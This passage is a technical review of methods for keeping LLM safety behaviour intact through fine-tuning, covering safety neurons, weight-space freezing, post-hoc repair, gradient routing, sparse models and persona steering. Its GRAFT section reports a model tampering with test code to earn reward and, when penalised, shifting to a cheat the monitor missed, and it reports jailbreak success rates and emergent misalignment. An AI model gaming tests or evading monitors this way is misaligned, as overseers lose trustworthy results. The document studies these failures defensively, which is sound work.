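Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compare a model before and after safety training. They study ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion weights. Both versions read the same prompts and responses, and each neuron's score is the typical difference between its activations in the two:

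$$s_i = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\left[\left(a_i^{\text{before}} - a_i^{\text{after}}\right)^2\right]}.$$

They then tested whether the highest-scoring neurons cause the safe behaviour. As the less safe model generated a response, they replaced those neurons' activations at every token with the safe model's. Replacing 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safe model's score. Replacing the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the lists of highest-scoring neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

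This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons can carry the effect of safety training, but it doesn't show that freezing their weights would protect that effect. Chen and colleagues used a training method that only rescales neurons' activations, so each neuron has the same underlying weights in the safe model and the less safe one, and the models differ in how active the neurons are. Freezing the weights would therefore not preserve this difference unless the developer also preserved the scaling factors and the neurons' inputs. Chen and colleagues say they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect the result.

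Many of the same neurons also matter for helpfulness. Chen and colleagues trained one version of each model to be harmless and another to be helpful, and about 15,000 of the neurons that changed most were the same in both. If they compared the top 20,000 neurons from each version, as in their main tests, the Jaccard overlap is 0.6. Two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 would share about 1,100.

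Helpfulness and safety need different activations from the neurons they share. Giving the harmless Llama 2 the helpful version's activations on these neurons raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points but also raised its harmfulness score by 9.7. The reverse swap lowered harmfulness by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern. If a developer wants to make a safe model more helpful, freezing the shared neurons could therefore hold back the new training, while leaving them trainable could weaken safety.

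Neuron rankings for reasoning correlated much less with those for safety, which suggests that training on mathematics should interfere less with safety. However, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found signs of overlap between reasoning and safety in *When Thinking Backfires*. They identified safety-critical neurons by comparing activations on harmful requests with those on versions reworded to make the model refuse. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy on mathematics by 18.2%, compared with 7.3% for random neurons. Part of this gap could arise because the chosen neurons are unusually active, so random neurons with similar activity would be a better control.

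### Directions in the weights

Neurons may be the wrong units if safety training changes many weights in a coordinated pattern. Ponkshe and colleagues tested for such patterns in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's to get an update $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$. Singular value decomposition splits this update into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. The first $k$ output directions form the columns of $U$.

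They then fine-tuned the safe model on new data and used the projection described earlier to split the resulting update $\Delta$ into a part along the leading safety directions, $UU^\top\Delta$, and a perpendicular part, $(I - UU^\top)\Delta$. For example, if an update has length 5, with a component of 3 along those directions and 4 perpendicular to them, the first part has 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length. If the leading directions were specific to safety, removing the first part should block harmful learning but leave useful learning mostly intact.

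As controls, Ponkshe and colleagues used $k$ random directions from the full decomposition of $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ and the leading directions of a random matrix. For both a mathematics dataset and a harmful one, the share of the squared length grew in proportion to $k$ and was about the same for the leading directions of $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ as for the controls. New training therefore didn't concentrate in the leading safety directions.

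But the part of the update in those directions had a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows models trained on mathematics with some harmful examples mixed in. In the middle three rows, Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the update in half of the possible directions. Another model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | 1.5B: maths | 1.5B: harm | 3B: maths | 3B: harm | 7B: maths | 7B: harm |
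|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Leading half | 0.55 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| Random half of the same directions | 0.53 | 1.63 | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| Half from a random matrix | 0.52 | 1.68 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 | 0.73 | 1.99 | 0.81 | 1.96 |

On the two smaller Qwen models, the leading half of the directions produced more mathematical ability and more harm than either random half. On the largest model, it produced more harm but no more mathematical ability, so the leading directions may be somewhat selective for harm. But when Ponkshe and colleagues removed the leading directions instead, harmfulness fell about as fast as it did with random ones and mathematical ability fell faster, which made the leading directions a worse choice for protection than random ones.

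They also checked whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold the main directions of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ columns, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Safety training and harmful training push behaviour in opposite ways, so one would expect them to use the same directions if safety had its own. But the update from harmful training overlapped most with the one from mathematics. When Ponkshe and colleagues used models trained only for safety, the safety update also overlapped most with the mathematics one.

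These results are compatible with those on safety neurons. The neuron experiments show that some parts of a model affect safety more than random parts do. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the parts that affect safety can be separated from those that affect usefulness. Chen and colleagues found that a neuron can be essential for refusing harmful requests and still be needed for other tasks.

### Penalties on sensitive directions

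Since a hard boundary is difficult to draw, some methods only discourage changes to the parts that seem to matter for safety. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, call their version AlignGuard-LoRA. It extends the Fisher penalty used in EWC from single weights to directions. It computes a matrix of averaged gradient products, $F = \mathbb{E}[\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top]$, and treats the directions with the largest eigenvalues as critical to alignment. It then splits the LoRA update into a part along those directions, $\Delta_A$, and a remainder $\Delta_T$. The main penalty is

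$$\lambda_A\,\lVert F^{1/2}\Delta_A\rVert_F^2.$$

If two critical directions have eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the penalty for the same change is nine times as large along the first as along the second. Further terms stabilise $\Delta_T$ and penalise its overlap with $\Delta_A$.

Das and colleagues report that AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the decline in safe behaviour by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new tasks. They tested only one Llama 3 model, and the 50% figure is the best case. They define $L$ as the loss on the new task, so the directions with the largest eigenvalues are those the new task is most sensitive to. They checked that movement along these directions reduces refusals, but penalising this movement might work simply by slowing training. Applying an equally strong penalty to random directions would help to test this.

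### Freezing in different coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that freezing fails because single weights are poor units. Their method, WSR-Tune, freezes combinations of weights. It records the inputs that each weight matrix $W$ receives while the model reads harmful requests paired with refusals. It then finds the perpendicular directions that carry most of those inputs' squared size and puts them in the columns of $U$. Because $UU^\top = I$, the layer can compute the same output as before with a rotated matrix:

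$$Wx = (WU)(U^\top x) = \widetilde W\,(U^\top x).$$

Each column of $\widetilde W$ holds the layer's response to one input direction. The method scores the entries of $\widetilde W$ by the size of their gradients on the refusals, freezes the top 10% in each matrix and trains the rest.

The earlier two-by-two matrix shows why this can help. Suppose harmful requests always produce inputs along $(1, 1)$. Then

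$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widetilde W = WU \approx \begin{pmatrix}2.12&0.71\\2.12&-0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

Freezing the first column of $\widetilde W$ keeps the response to $(1, 1)$ unchanged and leaves the other two entries free to train. In the original coordinates, a developer would have to freeze all four entries to do this. Freezing a whole column of $\widetilde W$ is the same as projecting that column's input direction out of every update. WSR-Tune freezes individual entries, so it protects only some of the outputs for each direction.

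Ponkshe and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they projected along output directions taken from weight changes, whereas WSR-Tune uses input directions taken from activations. However, they also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping activations, which suggests that protecting these input directions would interfere somewhat with other tasks.

Kim and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusals). For a safety-trained Llama-2-7B model, the share was 53.8% after fine-tuning with nothing frozen. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced it to 34.0%, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4%. WSR-Tune with 10% frozen reduced it to 14.7%, so the new coordinates roughly doubled the benefit of freezing 10%.

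They made much less difference on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on GSM8K.

| What was frozen | Harmful requests that succeeded | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Original weights with high safety scores | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune, 10% of rotated weights | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Here freezing the original weights accounted for 11.6 of the 13.9 points of improvement. Rotation added the other 2.3 points but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Neither comparison includes a random mask, so they don't show how much the safety scores contributed.

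It is also unclear how much of WSR-Tune's benefit comes from freezing. On the chat model, freezing 1% of the rotated weights worked as well as freezing 10%, with 6.8% of harmful requests succeeding. One explanation is that very few of the rotated weights matter for safety. Another is that training in rotated coordinates damages safety less, since optimisers such as Adam take different steps after a rotation. Training in rotated coordinates with nothing frozen would help distinguish between these explanations.

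WSR-Tune also did well on other models. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, it reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 10.0% to 1.4% and raised mathematics accuracy from 45.9% to 49.6%. The gains were smaller on models that ordinary fine-tuning had barely damaged, such as Gemma-2-9B, where that share fell from 5.4% to 5.0%.

Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune and RSN-Tune, and both often did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 55% of harmful requests succeeded with either method, compared with 9.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting some neurons shouldn't by itself raise that rate sixfold. Kim and colleagues chose learning rates separately for each method, which may have contributed to the increase. They also describe SN-Tune as freezing safety neurons during fine-tuning, whereas Zhao and colleagues train those neurons beforehand, so the two papers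 may not have tested the same procedure.

### Repairing the model after training

A developer can also let fine-tuning damage the safety weights and restore them afterwards. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, first build an exaggerated version of the safe model to use as a reference. If $W_0$ holds the weights before preference-based safety training and $W_a$ the weights after it, the reference is

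$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0),$$

with $\beta = 0.9$. A weight that safety training moved from 1.0 to 1.2 becomes 1.38. They then score the reference model's weights for importance to safe responses and compare the important regions with the same regions in the fine-tuned model. In the layers that differ most, they replace the fine-tuned model's values with the reference's. The repair requires no further training.

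Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using data in which 1% to 30% of the examples were harmful. On average, the model gave unsafe responses to 61.1% of harmful queries before the repair and 22.8% after it. Its accuracy on the reviews was 94.8% before and 95.1% after.

They also compared ways of choosing which weights to replace, using data with 5% harmful examples.

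| Weights replaced | Unsafe responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| Random | 46.1% | 95.8% |
| Chosen by Wanda | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| Chosen by NLSR's own score | 20.4% | 96.2% |

The choice of weights matters. Replacing randomly chosen weights achieved less than a third of the improvement, and choosing them with the pruning score Wanda achieved about 70% of it. Neither Wanda nor NLSR's own score, which uses a low-rank approximation of each layer's output, requires understanding how the model refuses.

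Much of the improvement came from the exaggerated reference. On a news classification task, 55.7% of responses to harmful queries were unsafe without repair. Copying weights from the ordinary safe model reduced this to 44.4%, and copying them from the exaggerated one reduced it to 29.9%. NLSR therefore adds safety as well as restoring it. A simpler method, RESTA, adds a safety update to the finished model without locating specific weights first. In Kim and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 20.8% to 10.6%, but mathematics accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

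### Ordinary and harmful training data

Safe behaviour is easier to protect when the new data is harmless. Training on mathematics problems, for example, doesn't reward a model for answering harmful requests, so any damage is a side effect. Data that contains harmful answers rewards unsafe behaviour, and training can use any unfrozen weight to produce it. Freezing the weights identified as safety-critical has not reliably kept models safe under harmful fine-tuning. One likely reason is that training still changes the inputs to the frozen weights.

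Even a small amount of harmful data can make a large difference to safety. When 1% of the training examples were harmful, Yi and colleagues' model gave unsafe responses 34% of the time before repair and 8% after. When 30% were harmful, the figures were 74% and 27%. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that existing defences weaken sharply as the share of harmful data rises, and attributes this to gradients from the user's data that directly oppose the safety objective. WSR-Tune's main tests used ordinary data such as mathematics problems, so its numbers can't be compared directly with NLSR's.

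Harmless datasets also vary in how much they damage safety. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, and the share of harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average. When they kept the problems but replaced the reasoning with simple copying, the share barely changed. When they used longer worked solutions, edited to remove careless shortcuts, the share fell in five of the eight models. The damage seems to depend on what the model learns from the data, which a map of the original model can't show.

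The training recipe may matter as much as the method of protection. Zhao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both report results for Llama-2-7B-Chat with SN-Tune and GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues' model complied with 38% of direct harmful requests, while Kim and colleagues' model complied with none. Some of this gap may come from their different versions of SN-Tune. But the gap is larger than the difference between most methods within either paper, so a percentage from one setup is a poor guide to how well a method will work in another.

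### Refusals and safety

Several of these studies measure safety by counting refusals, which is a narrow test. Zhao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both look for standard refusal phrases in their main tests. This method can count a confused or useless answer as unsafe, and it gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Kim and colleagues also used a model as a judge and found a similar advantage for WSR-Tune. Das and colleagues acknowledge that refusal and toxicity scores can miss problems such as manipulation and deception that depends on context.

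Refusing harmless prompts is also a failure. When Zong and colleagues copied all the safe model's MLP weights into the Qwen-based model, it also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. Copying the attention weights caused no mistaken refusals, but it led to far fewer refusals of harmful prompts. In the Llama pair, copying the MLP weights caused no mistaken refusals, though only five harmless prompts were available.

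Some combinations of MLP blocks gave more correct refusals than the full set, fewer mistaken ones, or both. But the best order for adding blocks depended on the benchmark used to find it, and different orders gave different trade-offs on a separate set of harmless prompts. A developer who used only harmful prompts to choose which weights to freeze could preserve the model's mistaken refusals along with its correct ones.

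## What are the alternatives to finding the weights after training?

Ordinary training does nothing to keep different abilities in different weights, which helps explain why researchers struggle to separate them afterwards. A developer can instead choose some weights in advance and make the model learn a particular ability there. Alternatively, the developer can let fine-tuning change any weight but restrict how it changes the model's activations or outputs.

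### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from which data. The model processes every example as usual, but a mask $m$ blocks some of the gradients that training sends back. For a layer with activations $a$, the method passes on

$$m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(a),$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the mask affects what the model learns but not what it outputs. Suppose a story about forests has a mask value of 1 for ten neurons in a layer and 0 for the others. Training on the story then changes the input weights of those ten neurons and leaves the input weights of the others alone.

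In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had routed only "California". They call this absorption. Once a region handles part of a topic, it also reduces the model's errors on related text, which leaves less error to drive learning of the topic elsewhere in the model. A developer therefore doesn't have to label every relevant example.

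The largest model in that paper had 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The model's loss rose by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion did a lot of general damage. A short round of training on web text repaired most of this damage. After the model had also trained on two of the hazardous texts, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on such texts, compared with 0.03 on web text.

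Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the general damage. Their version masks weight gradients instead of activation gradients, which also stops routed text from changing the layer's output matrix. It also switches the reserved weights off on some of the general text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. They trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia and, in each layer, reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

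Deleting the reserved parts removed more biology knowledge than leaving every article on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment out of the training data. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, compared with 13 million for a model treated with a standard unlearning method. The model with the deleted parts was also slightly worse on general topics, about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less compute.

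Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge leaks outside the reserved weights when labels are missing. They trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it. The share that leaked fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues later used a method called GRAM to build removable modules for several kinds of dangerous knowledge. AE Studio reports testing GRAM on models with up to 5 billion weights.

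All of these models learned with routing from the start of pretraining. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied it after pretraining. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developer didn't intend. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two sets of MLP neurons, called "retain" and "forget". When a monitor flags an answer as cheating, only the forget neurons learn from it. Both sets learn from all other answers, and the developer deletes the forget neurons after training.

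They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by tampering with the test code. The monitor detected only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalised the answers it flagged, the model learned to cheat in another way and did so about 26% of the time. With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before they deleted the forget neurons and almost never afterwards. In a version where cheating was impossible, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they added and deleted the same neurons without routing, the model solved about as many puzzles but still cheated 22% of the time.

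The largest test used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B. When prompted to cheat on coding tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model cheated about 30% of the time. This result comes from a single training run and 99 test tasks.

GRAFT can also reduce learning. Ward and colleagues found that it often did worse on the intended task than penalising flagged answers, possibly because some useful learning ends up in the forget neurons and is lost when they are removed. The method includes some training with those neurons switched off. Without this training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six small test environments.

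These experiments show that routing can put a behaviour where a developer can delete it, but protecting the behaviour would require freezing that region instead. A developer could, for example, route refusals to known neurons and freeze them in every later round of fine-tuning. The neurons would still receive changed inputs from trainable layers, so the deletion results don't show that the refusals would survive. GRAFT offers a different kind of protection because it never changes the original weights. Deleting both sets of new neurons restores the original model exactly, though it also removes everything the model has learned since.

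### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made abilities easier to locate by training models with very few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained these models on Python code and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

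Each edge in these circuits is a single weight, so a developer could freeze a circuit directly, which isn't possible in ordinary transformers. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so freezing the nine would leave 32 that training could still change. Even freezing all 41 would leave almost all of the model's weights trainable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

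Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. They haven't yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models to match the strongest ordinary ones. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee one circuit per task, since Wu and colleagues found that circuits in sparse models still depended on the template.

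A sparse model might instead help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Because the bridges translate activations rather than weights, they don't identify which of the ordinary model's weights to freeze.

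### Confining what fine-tuning changes

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, start with an ordinary model and try to fit a new behaviour into a small part of its weights. They fine-tune the model as usual, call the resulting change $\Delta W$, and write the weights as

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + M \odot \Delta W,$$

where $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones. Each row and column of a matrix has a switch, and a weight can differ from its original value only if both of its switches are on. Training then adjusts $\Delta W$ and turns off as many switches as it can, as long as the loss on the new task stays below a set limit. Setting the whole mask to zero restores the original model.

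They tested this on models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The table shows the results of teaching each model to refuse harmful requests, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with the mask confining the change.

| Model | Share of mask at zero | Refusals, ordinary | Refusals, confined | MMLU, original | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 40.3 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
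| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81% | 100% | 96.5% | 54.1 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 100% | 97.5% | 59.8 | 50.1 | 57.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 84% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 48.5 | 47.1 | 48.6 |

On Mistral-7B, confining the change recovered about 70% of the general knowledge score that ordinary fine-tuning had lost, while refusals fell by only 2.5 points. But confining the change moved every model's score back towards the original, including the two that fine-tuning had improved. One would expect this from any smaller change, regardless of which weights it affects. Testing a mask with the same number of randomly chosen switches would show whether it matters which switches are chosen.

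Some behaviours were harder to confine. When Lin, He and colleagues trained the models to write like Shakespeare, only 30% to 55% of the mask could be zero. On Mistral-7B, the style score fell from 1.75 to 1.18 out of 5. A writing style affects almost every word, so it may need changes in more of the model than a refusal does.

### Changing activations during fine-tuning

Interpretability can also guide training without selecting any weights. Researchers have mostly tried this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They look for a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents the unwanted trait. For example, to find the direction for an "evil" persona, they take the average activation under a prompt that asks for evil answers and subtract the average under one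 that asks for helpful answers. The result is called a persona vector.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, removes the direction from the activations during training and leaves them alone afterwards. If $v$ has length 1, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. Layers that receive the changed activation can't learn to rely on the trait, and earlier layers get no gradient that would strengthen it.

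In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt tested this idea. Removing a persona direction throughout a low-rank fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction left the rate at 4.4%. When they trained all the weights of a 32-billion-weight model, removing the persona direction cut the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%.

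The same paper reports that removing a persona direction from the weight gradients, instead of from the activations, had no effect on misalignment. Methods that protect a direction by projecting it out of weight updates may therefore fail too. If the model already has weights that write to the persona direction, training may only need to change what activates them.

Preventative steering, also from 2025, adds the unwanted direction during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training data would raise a trait's strength from 1 to 5. If the developer adds 4 throughout training, the strength is already 5, so the weights don't need to change, and removing the 4 returns the strength to 1. If the developer subtracts 4 instead, the weights have to supply 9 to reach 5, and the strength rises to 9 once steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt saw this happen in a full fine-tuning run, where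 steering away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%.

Preventative steering only partly works. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion weights on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the models' trait scores rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, the scores were still 28–95%. Increasing the steering strength changed MMLU accuracy by at most about two points.

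Steering also changed behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. Training on the hallucination data made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests, and steering against hallucination reversed much of this. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score only fell to 77.3%. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often on one safety test and slightly less often on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences may be noise, but the large ones show that a model's refusals can change even when its MMLU score stays stable.

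Preventative steering is harder to use with RL because the model has to write its own answers while the unwanted direction is active. If steering makes those answers bad enough, few earn a reward and the model has little to learn from. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) found that steering towards an evil persona could stop a model from learning an RL task at all. In Ward and colleagues' puzzles, steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT.

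*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses steering to correct the reward instead. Suppose a dataset of people's preferences accidentally rewards flattery. The method compares the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with and without steering towards flattery,

$$A(x, y) = \log p_{\text{steered}}(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x),$$

and subtracts a multiple of $A$ from the reward. If steering makes an answer twice as likely, $A$ is about 0.69 and the reward falls. If steering doesn't change an answer's probability, its reward stays the same.

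### Constraining outputs

A developer can also measure changes in the model's outputs and penalise them directly. The penalty on changed outputs that Kaplan and colleagues tested is called self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, to teach it the question format, and saved a copy as a "teacher". They then trained on new and known facts together and minimised

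$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta\right),$$

where the second term grows as the model's predictions move away from the teacher's. The weights can move as far as they like if their changes cancel out, whereas EWC penalises each weight's movement separately.

Self-distillation kept more of the old facts than LoRA or any of the penalties on weight changes. But it had an advantage in this test, because half of the training questions covered facts the model already knew and its penalty kept the model's answers to those questions from changing.

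The method also worked on the Alpaca instructions. The judge model preferred the self-distilled model's answers 52.3% of the time, about five points more often than after attention-only training. Accuracy on old facts was 85.2%, less than a point below attention-only training.

An output penalty can still interfere with learning when the new task requires very different behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues found that penalising divergence from the original model prevented emergent misalignment but hindered learning on an artificial arithmetic task. Kaplan and colleagues instead used a teacher that had already learned the question format, so their penalty restricts learning differently. Penalising divergence from the original model adds only modest overhead with LoRA, because switching off the LoRA addition gives the original model's predictions, so no second copy has to be stored.

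### Replaying data and using RL

Replay mixes examples of old behaviour into the new training data. Kaczér and colleagues used a public set of harmless instructions and answers in place of a model's original data. Random examples were only moderately effective against misalignment and made the model's answers less coherent. Choosing the examples worked better. For each one, they compared the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, $\overline{L}_{\text{mis}}$, with that of the aligned model, $L_{\text{al}}$:

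$$s = \frac{\overline{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. High-scoring examples are those that a model would get worse at if it became misaligned.

Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model less coherent on ordinary questions, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. Using the remaining examples gave the best overall results of the methods they compared, which included preventative steering and the output penalty. The model stayed aligned and coherent and still learned the new tasks. However, preparing the data requires training some misaligned models first.

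Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL limits forgetting without an explicit penalty. RL can reinforce only answers that the model already gives sometimes. If the model writes 16 answers to a question, an answer with a probability of 0.3 will almost certainly appear, but one with a probability of 0.001 has only a 1.6% chance of appearing. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the given answer, however unlikely the model was to write it. This helps explain why RL changes the model's outputs less than supervised fine-tuning does. RL also preserved more of the original circuit in Rojas Nunez and colleagues' comparison of the two methods.

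The same property makes RL a poor way to teach new facts, because a model will rarely guess an invented author's birthplace. RL also risks teaching a model to cheat. Without safeguards, the model trained on Ward and colleagues' puzzles learned to do so on most of its attempts.

### What laboratories use interpretability for

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that the work should address safety problems in today's models.

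The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. For fine-tuning, that would mean trying a lower learning rate, replay or self-distillation before searching for a circuit to freeze.

Much of this work doesn't require knowing which weights produce a behavior. For example, a developer can notice signs of cheating by reading a model's reasoning. GRAM comes closer to giving a developer known weights to protect, but it reserves them before training instead of finding them through interpretability. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says none of its production models use GRAM and that it isn't sure any ever will.
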